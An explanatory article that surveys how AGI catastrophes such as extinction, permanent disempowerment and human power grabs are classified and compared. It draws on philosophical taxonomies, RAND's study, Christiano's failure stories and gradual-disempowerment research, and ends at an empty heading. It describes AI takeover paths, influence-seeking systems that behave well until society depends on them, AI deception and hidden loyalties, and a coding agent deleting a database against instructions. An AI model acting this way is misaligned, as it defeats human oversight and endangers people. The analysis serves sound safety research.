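# Catastrophic outcomes of artificial general intelligence: how extinction, loss of control and extreme power concentration are described and compared

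## What counts as a catastrophic outcome, and what is a scenario?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Philosophers, AI researchers and, more recently, governments have described several quite different ways things could go irreparably wrong once AGI exists. Everyone might die. People might survive, even in comfort, while AI systems decide what happens. A handful of people might use AI to rule everyone else, or a few owners might end up with nearly everything of value. All of these outcomes are called AI catastrophes, so two writers who seem to disagree about how likely catastrophe is may have different outcomes in mind.

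### AGI, misalignment and takeover

Writers define AGI differently. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require AI whose thinking is at least as broad and skilled as a well-educated adult's, and they propose measuring it with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects this and most rival definitions, arguing in part that human cognition is not very general either. For comparing catastrophes, the exact threshold matters less than the fact that AI beyond it could replace people in most of the work that economies, armies and governments depend on.

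Only some accounts of catastrophe require superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that more limited systems can already be hard to control when organisations deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions.

A misaligned AI system is one that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, lists two ways this can happen. Developers may specify an objective that only roughly matches what they want, or the system may learn a goal that fits its training data and keep pursuing it in situations where it no longer fits. Neither requires the system to be hostile to people. Sienicki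 and Sienicki add that more resources, continued operation and greater freedom of action can help with many different objectives, so a system might seek them as means, though this does not mean that every capable system will.

Bengio and colleagues use "misalignment" more broadly, to mean conflict with the intentions or values of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The narrower sense is more useful here because the broader one also covers an AI system that helps a general seize a country. That system conflicts with the values of nearly everyone who lives there, but it does exactly what its user wants, so better control over the AI would not help the residents.

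In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes, while in a human takeover, one person or a small group uses AI to gain that control. Either might happen through a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to defeat or dominate all rivals combined.

Disempowerment is broader. It means that people lose meaningful influence over the course of civilisation, whether or not they stay alive and well off. It can happen without anyone seizing power. Bengio and colleagues use "passive loss of control" for cases where societies come to rely so heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions that human control gradually weakens.

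### Two classifications of existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Two classifications have shaped most later writing on the subject, and neither was made specifically for AI.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the older one in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Bostrom's measuring point is technological maturity, the stage at which a civilisation has come close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that is feasible. Humanity can miss a good future in four ways:

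- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before it reaches maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches maturity, for instance because civilisation collapses and does not recover.
- **Flawed realisation:** humanity reaches maturity, but in a form that is dismal and beyond repair.
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them.

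This classification has no separate class for rule by a few people. A world dictatorship that pushes technology to its limits for the rulers' purposes counts as a flawed realisation. If the rulers freeze research because new inventions might threaten them, the result is permanent stagnation. If they seize a civilisation that was already mature and flourishing, it is subsequent ruination. The class depends on when the regime arrives and what it does with technology, so it indicates little about what living under the regime would be like.

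In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. According to a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, this definition does not leave out the value of other animals or of successors to our species. Ord sorts catastrophes by a different principle, which is the aspect of the future that gets locked in, or becomes practically impossible to reverse. He distinguishes three kinds: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), and a world where civilisation carries on in a terrible form "with little or no value" (unrecoverable dystopia).

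Permanent rule by a few counts as a dystopia if it is bad enough. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord described such a case, in which a totalitarian regime has risen to global power, as "a world in chains". Ord also divides dystopias by whether none, some or most of their inhabitants want them. Dictatorship is the obvious example of a dystopia that only some want, since a minority forces its preferred world on the rest. But rulers who controlled what everyone read and heard might persuade most of their subjects to want that world too, and it could still have lost most of its value.

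How bad an outcome must be to count as catastrophic depends on one's ethics. Suppose an oligarchy permanently kept everyone at the living standard of today's rich countries. Many people would call that unjust but tolerable. A classical utilitarian, who adds up wellbeing across all the lives that could be lived, might call it an existential catastrophe because far more wellbeing was possible.

Lists drawn up for AI rearrange these classes in different ways. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists extinction, permanent disempowerment and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. Sienicki and Sienicki list extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, but have no separate category for a regime of human rulers. An "existential risk" figure based on the first list therefore covers a different set of events from one based on the second.

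Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, shows that a definition based only on extinction needs revision. Humanity will die out at some point whatever happens, so only premature extinction can count. Even that need not be a disaster if another intelligent and sentient kind of being, possibly AI, took our place and flourished. Sienicki and Sienicki, by contrast, count the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* as existential, on the stated assumption that humanity's prospects would disappear with it. An extinction-only definition also leaves out outcomes that seem about as bad, such as a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world and keeps most future people in misery. Greaves therefore looks for a definition that covers any event roughly as bad as premature extinction.

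The word "permanent" is also hard to apply. If a catastrophe is existential only when most of the future's value is actually lost, then, as Greaves observes, someone writing shortly after an AI-assisted totalitarian takeover could not be certain that it was existential, because the regime might still fall. An alternative definition uses expected value, the average value of possible futures weighted by their probability. Under that definition the takeover can count at once, because it has already ruined humanity's prospects as far as anyone can judge. Under either definition, calling a regime permanent is a claim about how likely it is to fall. The later comparison of outcomes considers how long such a regime could last.

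### End states and pathways

An end state is the lasting condition in which a scenario finishes. A pathway is the chain of events and conditions that leads to it. Very different pathways can lead to the same end state, such as a permanent dictatorship.

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, wrote *Extreme power concentration* for 80,000 Hours, a group that advises people on careers. It describes a military coup carried out with AI as one pathway to such concentration. Developers might train military systems to obey a head of state instead of the law, someone might build in a secret loyalty that testers fail to notice, or an attacker might hack many systems at once. The plotters would then need few or no human accomplices.

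In the other pathway, power concentrates without a coup. Automation makes most people's work worth little, and governments come to draw most of their revenue from AI companies instead of citizens, so they lose one of their self-interested reasons to look after the public. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a world where elections still take place and voters go along because they are getting richer, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe. If that arrangement becomes impossible to undo, the outcome is much the same as after a coup. The defences have little in common, though, because a wealth tax would not stop a coup and auditing for secret loyalties would not restore the tax base.

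One starting point can also lead to opposite end states. An invented story in Hadshar's profile begins with an AI race between the United States and China. In 2029 a company called Apex AI automates AI research. The US government, afraid of being overtaken, places all American AI development under a secret council of officials and executives. By 2035 the council's decisions shape world markets, and the executives of two companies steer the council through the AI systems that advise it.

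The outcome changes if the systems that everyone has hurried into service are misaligned and steer the council towards their own aims. The race, the secrecy and the dependence on AI advice stay the same, but the executives have lost control along with everyone else. If the systems' aims are incompatible with human survival, the scenario can end in extinction. 80,000 Hours argues more generally that some of the same dynamics could let either misaligned AI systems or the people in charge of AI seize power.

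Distinguishing outcomes from scenarios also helps prevent the common mistake of treating evidence for an early step, such as AI wrecking a financial system or even bringing down states, as if it established the final outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each further step needs its own support, and extinction needs strong support because people live in many places, depend on infrastructure to different degrees, and can adapt. Similarly, a successful power grab would not by itself amount to world dictatorship, because no single institution today makes all the important decisions.

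### Four properties for comparing end states

Sienicki and Sienicki describe the condition of the world by three quantities: human survival, the capacity of civilisation, and human agency, which they put on a rough scale from 0 to 1. They acknowledge that the agency scale does not specify how influence is distributed among people. This is a serious gap for a comparison that includes dictatorship, because the world is under human direction whether ten people run it or eight billion voters do.

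The following sections therefore compare end states by who survives, who decides, how resources are shared, and whether the condition can be reversed. The table gives the typical case for each end state.

| End state | Who survives? | Who decides? | How are resources shared? | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Nobody | AI systems, or nobody | No people remain to share them | No |
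| Unrecoverable collapse | Some people, perhaps very few | Scattered groups of survivors, with little power over the long run | There is little to share | No, though survivors could not be sure of it |
| Permanent disempowerment by AI | Possibly everyone | AI systems, or automated institutions that people cannot redirect | Anything from destitution to plenty, but not by people's choice | No, once every realistic means of regaining influence has gone |
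| Human takeover | Probably most people, at the rulers' discretion | One person or a small group | As the rulers choose | Only if the rulers give way, fall out or lose their grip on AI |
| Extreme wealth concentration | Probably nearly everyone | Existing institutions on paper; perhaps the owners in practice | A few own nearly everything, and others depend on transfers | Yes, while a state can still tax and redistribute |

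AI takeover has no row in the table because it is an event that can lead to extinction or disempowerment. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) similarly states that permanent loss of control need not result in extinction, but that the result would be locked in indefinitely. Human takeover is also an event, but here the term also covers the regime that follows.

That regime is one form of extreme power concentration, in which a very small group holds power that nobody else can check or remove. Extreme wealth concentration becomes another form if the wealthy grow strong enough to ignore the law. The world is some distance from that, since by 80,000 Hours' figures no country earns more than a quarter of world income and no company earns as much as 1%. But Bengio and colleagues warn that AI adoption may shift earnings from workers to the owners of capital.

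### Scenarios, forecasts and probabilities

A scenario is a consistent account of one possible future, offered for analysis and not necessarily as a prediction. One example is the Apex AI story, which 80,000 Hours call "very stylised", noting that things could go in many other ways. The story would still serve its purpose if 2029 passed without any such company, because it is meant to show how a council, a race and a set of AI advisers could interact. Detail helps to show this, but every added detail also makes the whole story less likely to come true. Analysts have several methods for building sets of scenarios that cover more possibilities than one story can.

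A forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually by some date, and events can show it to be wrong. A publication can contain both scenarios and forecasts. Bengio and colleagues, for example, used new research to make both more specific in their 2026 edition.

Small changes in how an event is defined can greatly change its estimated probability. 80,000 Hours cites a 2023 survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047, but put the date for a 50% chance of automating all human occupations at 2116. AI has advanced a great deal since the survey, but the 69-year gap between the answers to two such similar questions is a reason to be cautious about any single figure.

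These numbers also aren't based on the kind of evidence used for insurance tables. Ord explained to Fitch that scientists like to estimate a probability by watching many trials, which nobody can do for an event that would end the experiment. The numbers are instead evidential probabilities, which are judgements based on the best evidence available, and Ord concedes that they involve a good deal of conjecture.

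Conditions matter as much as wording. Sienicki and Sienicki split the probability of a permanent end state into a part that comes with a civilisation-scale catastrophe and a part that comes without one:

*P*(permanent end state) = *P*(catastrophe) × (1 − *Q*) + *P*(permanent end state without catastrophe)

Here *Q* is the chance of avoiding every permanent end state once the catastrophe has happened. As an invented example, suppose someone gives a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe and an 80% chance to avoiding every permanent end state if it happens. The first part is then 20% of 10%, or 2%. If the same person gives 3% to a slow disempowerment with no catastrophe, the total is 5%. Asked about "the risk from AI", this person could honestly answer 10%, 2% or 5%.

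## How could advanced AI cause human extinction or permanent collapse?

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort the ways AI could cause omnicide, their word for killing all or almost all people. Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Tsimerman, a mathematician at Toronto, wrote the taxonomy because people who hear warnings of extinction often ask how it could happen. They leave out extinction through falling birth rates, which would be less abrupt and so arguably less urgent to prevent.

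### Five classes of killing

The taxonomy depends on who, if anyone, meant to kill:

1. If no intent to kill lay behind the event, it was unintentional.
2. If a state had that intent, it was omnicide by states.
3. If some other institution had it, such as a company, it was omnicide by institutions.
4. If a small group or a single person had it, it was omnicide by individuals.
5. If only AI systems had it, it was omnicide by AI.

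These classes cover every possible case. The killing is either intended or not, and any intent must belong to people or to AI systems. People act through a state, through another institution, or on their own.

The classes can still overlap. A government might start a war that AI systems then finish on their own initiative. To make the classes exclusive, Critch and Tsimerman assign each event to the first class on the list that fits, so this war counts as omnicide by states. The AI class therefore includes only cases in which no human shared the intent, so it understates how often AI systems might do some of the killing.

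Critch and Tsimerman classify the killing of nearly everyone as intentional even if the plan was to kill only some people, borrowing the legal doctrine of transferred intent. They illustrate each class with one invented story and give no probabilities.

In the unintentional case, companies use language models to handle their correspondence, and humanoid robots become common. People befriend the robots, more and more countries grant some of them legal rights, and robots join the workforce as legal persons. Before long they produce and buy most goods and outnumber human voters. Farmland earns more with solar panels than with crops, so region after region gives up agriculture. Pollution that poisons people doesn't harm the machines. The machines kill those who revolt, but most of the remaining people starve or die from other side effects of the machine economy.

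The first half of this story is a version of gradual disempowerment. Economic weakness alone doesn't explain the starvation, because governments today feed many people who have little economic power. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, people lose their political power too, so the story depends on legislatures agreeing to create a robot majority.

Automation makes states less dependent on trade and so less reluctant to fight. They guard their borders with millions of drones and program their red lines into the software, partly to look tough in negotiations. One violation triggers an automatic reprisal, which crosses a more serious red line for the other side. Leaders who want to stop the exchange find it difficult and look weak at home, and the machines can keep fighting while the people they were defending die.

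The company case starts with robotics firms that no longer need anyone else, because their robots can mine, manufacture and build more robots. Legislatures cannot agree on how to regulate them. Employees who trust the government leave, and those who stay become more loyal to the firm than to their country. When one firm destroys foreign spy drones and launches an unauthorised counterattack, its own government tries to control it. The firm responds with a covert cyberattack, and the government sends in the military. Robotics firms elsewhere fear the same treatment, and several end up fighting their own governments. One of them, in desperation, protects its own staff against a biological weapon and then releases it, hoping to bargain for their safety. The bargaining fails and most of humanity dies.

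In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario about individuals, small groups want to wipe out humanity, some to avenge past atrocities and others to end human suffering. AI lets them plan an attack that would once have had too many points of failure.

In the last case, society confines general AI systems to closed facilities but lets narrower ones act freely, in the mistaken belief that the narrower ones have no drives. A social media system has acquired a drive to survive from imitating people. It obtains a copy of a general system, and the two take over the internet. Some people side with the AI systems, and that side wins the world war that follows. The survivors live pleasantly for a time while the AI systems build an economy that runs without people. Eventually the systems use living things, including humans, as raw material. One ending of *AI 2027* and the story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone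 Dies* belong to the same class.

### What must fail before a disaster becomes extinction

Omnicide in this sense can leave survivors, so it is not quite the same as extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the route from a harmful process to a permanent end state into steps:

harmful process → serious effects in the world → spread across society → failed intervention → civilisation-scale catastrophe → failed survival or recovery → permanent end state

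They offer this chain as an illustration, and some disasters would skip or merge steps. The chain is useful as a checklist because each step needs its own support.

People can often stop a harmful process partway. They can switch off an AI system if they notice the danger in time, know which machines are running it, and can manage without those machines. This is much harder when several organisations run copies of the system or essential services depend on it. Even a successful shutdown does not undo what people and other systems have already done based on its output.

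If intervention fails, extinction still requires the deaths of scattered people who barely rely on banks or power grids. An extinction scenario therefore needs either a cause of death that does not depend on infrastructure or something that seeks out and kills the survivors group by group.

A collapse is permanent only if the survivors permanently lose the ability to rebuild. For Sienicki and Sienicki, rebuilding means restoring enough capacity for a viable human future, even without today's institutions or technology. A long delay doesn't prove that recovery is impossible, since a society that has not rebuilt after three centuries might do so in the fourth. A claim of permanent collapse therefore has to include something that would keep preventing recovery.

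These safeguards may also fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that intervention, survival in dispersed places and recovery each have a 10% chance of failing. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them fail is one in a thousand. If they share a weakness, such as reliance on the same communications, it could be as high as one in ten. A hostile AI system would be an especially bad shared weakness because, unlike an earthquake, it might search for survivors.

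### Growing fragility without a takeover

Martin (2024), in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, uses the term "Decay" for scenarios in which AI could weaken civilisation without anyone taking over and without a single destructive war. Several of these scenarios draw on a 2019 survey in which researchers wrote in dangers that were not on the survey's list.

The scenarios share a starting point ten to twenty years from now. AI is at work in almost every field, regulation is haphazard, and AI systems do roughly what their operators want. Martin scores each scenario from 1 to 10 for how plausible it is given that starting point, and again for severity, where 10 means certain existential catastrophe. The scores are first impressions, not the product of a model. Three of them show the pattern:

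| Scenario | What happens | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned Metrics | Many competing companies rush out unreliable AI, and medicine, welfare and the courts rely on it anyway | 7 | 2 |
| Monolithic Monopoly | One company dominates AI, manipulates governments and the public, and fights safety rules | 6 | 3 |
| Cascading Collapse | A cyberattack on one country's financial system spreads through automated economies worldwide | 4 | 4 |

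The more plausible of these scenarios are also less severe. Even in Cascading Collapse, where Martin thinks millions might die, experts slowly rebuild the damaged systems. Martin compares the harm to a major non-nuclear war and considers extinction very unlikely. Other Decay scenarios involve mass addiction to virtual companions and AI persuasion that spreads extremist values.

Martin makes an exception for the 21st Century Visigoths scenario. In it, AI helps small groups recruit technical experts and develop weapons of mass destruction, until millions of people have the means to make them. Repeated attacks then make rebuilding harder and harder. Martin thinks this may be as dangerous as the AI-driven war scenarios, which rank as the biggest threat in the report overall.

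It is also the Decay scenario with the clearest reason why a collapsed civilisation might stay collapsed, because people who could cause the collapse could also attack the recovery. But the collapse might destroy the laboratories and supply chains that the attackers need, and survivors could then eventually rebuild in relative safety unless the weapons remained usable. Martin finds no obvious path from most of the other Decay scenarios to existential catastrophe, and treats them mainly as conditions that make other disasters more likely.

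### The RAND study

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), a study by the American research institute RAND, examined whether AI could kill every human, not whether it would try. It counted nothing short of complete extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains its design in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed.

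RAND examined three threats, including nuclear war, which did not meet its standard for an extinction threat. Nine countries hold more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, and RAND judged that even if all of them exploded, some people would most likely survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter.

The RAND team found extinction by disease harder to dismiss. An outbreak that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team thought a deliberate attack might kill nearly everyone it reached. The main obstacle to extinction would be communities that cut themselves off, which an AI system would have to find and destroy by other means. RAND could not determine whether disease was a likely route to extinction and did not rule it out.

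The third threat was deliberate heating of the planet. Ordinary climate change would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles, but a hostile actor might aim for far more extreme warming. In passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND's team calls such warming "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but adds that it is unclear what AI would contribute.

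According to Vermeer, an AI system could cause extinction only if it met four conditions. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the relevant physical systems, either persuade people to help it or hide its actions for long enough, and keep running after the people who maintained it had died. Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard, but possible, for AI to cause extinction, and that this remote possibility does not justify giving up AI's benefits.

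This result is weaker than the original hypothesis, since only nuclear war was ruled out entirely. RAND also warns that someone might combine several threats, and that a small surviving population could die out in the next natural disaster.

The team also concluded that extinction is implausible unless some actor deliberately seeks it. This conclusion covers only the three threats in the study, so it does not rule out Critch and Tsimerman's starvation case, in which nobody attacks humanity as a whole but farmland disappears because other uses of the land pay better.

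The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI system could take control without first killing everyone. In 1940, for example, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants. Once in control, an AI system could cause extinction by any method and over any length of time. The Observatory also sees no reason why a superior intelligence would limit itself to RAND's three methods, or wait for capable robots when it could hire or deceive people.

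The Rotterdam comparison leaves out the days of invasion before the surrender, but it is right that conquerors usually need to kill only a small share of a population. The example is also about conquest rather than extinction. Most of the Dutch survived the occupation because the occupiers did not set out to kill the whole population. If AI systems take control first, what happens to people afterwards depends largely on those systems' goals, which RAND deliberately set aside.

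### Would a misaligned AI kill people?

One reason to expect deaths is that people depend on resources an AI system could use. A system with the goal of getting as much computing power as possible would need land, energy and materials. It might cover farmland with machinery or overheat the planet with its industry, without regard for the people living there. Critch and Tsimerman's AI case ends similarly. People could also threaten the system by switching it off, sabotaging it, or building a second superintelligence with different aims, and killing them would remove that danger.

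Sceptics answer that powerful agents with conflicting aims seldom wipe each other out. Humans protect bees because bees pollinate crops. They avoid jellyfish instead of exterminating them, and they rarely think about plankton. Rival companies and even criminal gangs often find it easier to look for new business than to destroy each other, partly because desperate opponents can do a lot of damage. By analogy, a misaligned AI would probably cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. Greater ability alone does not change this, since it makes both killing people and avoiding them easier.

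Each of these comparisons has a weakness. Plankton are a poor guide because people have little other use for most of the open ocean. People have wiped out species they barely noticed in places where they wanted the land, such as the rainforests. An AI system whose only goal was to master Go might be harmless, but one that kept expanding would not be.

Cooperation lasts only while people can offer something that the AI system cannot get more easily elsewhere. People might do physical work for it or train its robots, but the training eventually ends. Engines took over most of the work horses did, and horses survive largely because people like them.

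People can deal with jellyfish by avoiding them, because jellyfish cannot invent weapons. An AI system would have reason to do more than avoid people, since people who have built one superintelligence might build another. It would not necessarily have to kill them, though, because a system strong enough to take over the world could probably stop people from building advanced computers and otherwise leave them alone.

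AI systems that had spread beyond Earth might also give up almost nothing by leaving people enough to live on, because civilisation today uses less than a ten-trillionth of the Sun's energy output. If even a few of these systems cared slightly about people, or wanted to keep promises they had made to human allies, some people would probably survive.

Critics of this argument say that sparing people would hinder an AI system most at the beginning, when all of its industry is on Earth and any delay slows its expansion. A slight interest in humans could also have unpleasant results, such as keeping a few of them in something like a zoo. And an AI system that cares slightly about humans might not give them even a small share of resources, just as a builder may feel a little sorry for the ants on a site and still spend nothing on moving them.

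Defenders reply that intelligent beings do not always kill when it is efficient, since most people would not kill everyone on Earth in exchange for a galaxy. It is uncertain whether AI training would produce the same reluctance in a system whose other aims had gone wrong.

An AI system that was willing to spare people might still kill many of them while taking power. It could start a world war or massacre a population it considered hard to control, and rival AI systems could ruin the environment while competing. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a piece from the AI safety group Redwood Research that describes itself as low-effort and speculative, concludes that a takeover would kill a large fraction of people but probably not everyone. *My views on doom*, an essay reproduced on Longterm Wiki, also gives a good chance of AI systems taking over without killing everyone.

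Redwood Research adds that moderate disagreements about the death toll, such as whether a takeover would kill 25% or 90% of humanity, should not change people's actions much. This makes sense for someone deciding whether to help prevent a takeover, since both outcomes would be horrific. It is less helpful for comparing a takeover with a human dictatorship, because which is worse could depend on how many people survive.

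People who survived the takeover might not be safe afterwards. If the AI systems in control had a hypothetical 0.1% chance each year of deciding to get rid of humanity, the chance of this happening within a thousand years would be about 63%. But the yearly chance could fall to almost nothing if the systems had stable aims and no further reason to fear people. Long-term survival would then depend on those aims staying the same, which people could not enforce.

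## How could people survive but lose control to AI systems?

AI systems could seize power and leave people alive, perhaps because sparing them took few resources. People could also lose control gradually, without a seizure, by handing over work and decisions until they could no longer take them back. A seizure requires AI systems that pursue power against human wishes, but gradual loss of control might happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

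### A takeover with survivors

The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three losses that people might suffer after an AI takeover. Under domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and can make them do things they would not otherwise do. Incapacitation destroys people's ability to build good lives, for example by cutting them off from food, shelter or company. Disenfranchisement means that humanity no longer influences the decisions that shape civilisation, whether through elections or a human dictator.

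Someone can suffer one of these without the others. People on a well-supplied reservation, for example, might have friends, good food and absorbing hobbies but no say in what AI systems did with the rest of the planet. They would be disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Of the three, disenfranchisement is closest to what most writers mean by permanent disempowerment.

The usual argument that AI could take over starts with AI systems that outnumber people, outperform them in many fields, and already run much of the economy and the armed forces. If these systems could coordinate and sought more power as a means to their other goals, they might succeed. Bales doubts that AI will seek power insatiably. He concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting them to become that powerful is speculative.

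### Christiano's two-part story

Many later accounts of slow failure go back to *What failure looks like*, a short essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019). It describes two ways to fail and rejects the familiar picture of a malicious AI system that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone.

One way people could lose control is by having AI systems optimise what is easy to measure. A city can count reported crimes more easily than it can tell how safe people are. An AI system told to lower the count might prevent crimes, or it might discourage people from reporting them. People can correct a bad measure when they see the harm, but this becomes harder as AI systems grow more capable and their plans more complicated. Eventually the figures look excellent, but nobody understands how they were achieved, and people can no longer steer society towards things they care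 about but cannot measure.

The second involves AI systems that seek influence. Developers train systems by searching for ones that perform well, and a system that wanted influence would have reason to perform well because that would get it put to use. Such systems might spread through the economy and behave properly while people could still recover from a breakdown. Once society depended too heavily on automation to survive many systems failing together, behaving well would no longer be in their interest. A war or cyberattack might then set off a chain of failures. The systems would not need to have planned this together, because the same change in circumstances would affect all of them.

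One objection is that the most influential systems would lose the most from a breakdown, so they would police the others. That might delay the failure, but people would then rely on systems they could not remove.

The essay's gentle tone misled some readers. In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that it left people thinking no robot armies were involved, and cited a Vox article as an example. Christiano agreed that armed force was important in the second part. For the first part, he thought developers could probably build systems that really did avoid killing people, at least for a while, but he expected AI progress to be so fast by then that a robot takeover might follow within about a year.

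Shulman also doubted that people could remain for long in a world where they had lost only some of their control. He thought that if AI systems were still fairly well aligned, people would use them to undo the damage, and if people had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly everything else. He could imagine one exception, in which AI systems had taken over some countries, such as the United States and China, while Japan's remained under human control. If Shulman is right, the first part of Christiano's story describes a temporary stage, after which people either undo the damage or lose nearly everything.

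### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control slowly, without a final revolt by AI systems. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well today because people influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people to do the work and the thinking. The need for human labour is easy to overlook because no large society has ever run without it. In *Position*, a version of the argument for the machine-learning conference ICML, they stress that AI systems only have to be more competitive than people in almost every role for people to lose their influence, even if the systems do not coordinate or seek power.

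Companies would use AI to replace workers first and then the people who decide what to make and where to invest. As wages disappeared, human customers would account for less of total spending, and companies would have less reason to produce what people want.

Losing control this way might feel wonderful for years. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that goods and services would probably become much cheaper and better, and that people might live in luxury while the machine economy kept doubling. The danger comes when land or energy runs short again. An acre that keeps one family comfortable could instead be used to power computers running millions of virtual beings, and the government or others in the economy might come to see the family as "criminally decadent".

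States currently depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials, which Duvenaud thinks is why Western states have treated their citizens well for the last two or three centuries. AI could supply all three. People also have to move about freely to get to work, and AI would remove this less obvious protection. If 30% or 40% of the population had no job and plenty of time to block roads, a government might decide that it could no longer allow protest on today's terms, and people would lose their freedoms partly because their activism had become so effective.

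Culture has depended on people to create and pass it on, so ideas that badly harmed the people who held them tended to spread less well. As AI systems write, make films and keep people company, more ideas might pass from one machine to another, and those ideas could spread whether or not they were good for people.

If people lose influence over the economy, government or culture, they become more likely to lose it over the other two. Today, workers whose wages fall can vote for redistribution, and citizens whose government ignores them can strike or campaign. But money also buys political influence, governments write economic rules, and culture shapes what people are willing to object to. If people became weak in all three areas at once, they could no longer use their influence in one to recover it in another. Kulveit and colleagues think this could become permanent and amount to an existential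 catastrophe.

Gradual disempowerment may still take only a few years. The essay *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* calls it the "Phase 2" problem because it would remain after people had solved alignment and prevented catastrophic misuse in Phase 1.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a related distinction between two pathways to catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis is that an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event it would once have survived triggers its collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where emissions that each seem trivial add up to a significant total.

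In the example, set in 2040, fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design pathogens. Mass surveillance leads people to censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have appeared. Society might cope with any one of these problems, but when they all occur at once, a modest shock could spread from one system to the next, because a public that trusts neither its news nor its government is hard to organise in an emergency.

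Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in collapse, whereas the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear could produce a civilisation that was richer and more orderly than today's but no longer run by or for people. Christiano's scenario of influence-seeking systems combines a slow build-up with an abrupt finish.

Some risk models don't clearly separate a collapse from a gradual loss of human influence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control as an accumulation of disruptions that ends in a triggering event, but its example is people losing their jobs to AI until they can't afford basic necessities. The two problems need different defences, because backup systems and emergency plans make a collapse less likely but don't restore human influence over an economy that works well without people.

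### How severe, and how hard to stop?

Official definitions of loss of control vary widely. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Bengio and colleagues' safety report also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. When a coding system wiped a company's entire production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing, the incident fit the European definition but not the stricter one.

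To sort out such cases, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They grade events by severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how difficult it is to interrupt the harm. This gives three grades:

| Grade | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain |
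| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering, difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, but possible |
| Strict loss of control | Maximally severe and permanent events, such as human extinction |

The team reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage, which the team used to measure both severity and persistence. The team set the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion, adapting a threshold that the US government used for national-level events. All 12 scenarios, four of which are extinction scenarios, are above that line, with estimated damage ranging from about $30 billion to $550 trillion.

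Stix and colleagues say that none of their boundaries are exact, and the upper one is particularly hard to apply. They place it where humanity loses control over its future "in an absolute sense". That sounds like permanent disempowerment, yet they left disempowerment out of the study because it was too uncertain to estimate. Their measure would also suit it poorly, because if people grew richer every year while losing all influence, the economic damage might be zero or even negative. And because each scenario has the same score for severity and persistence, the graph does not distinguish a brief disaster from a mild condition that lasts forever. The scale works better for blackouts and pandemics than for the slow loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

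### Would owners stop it?

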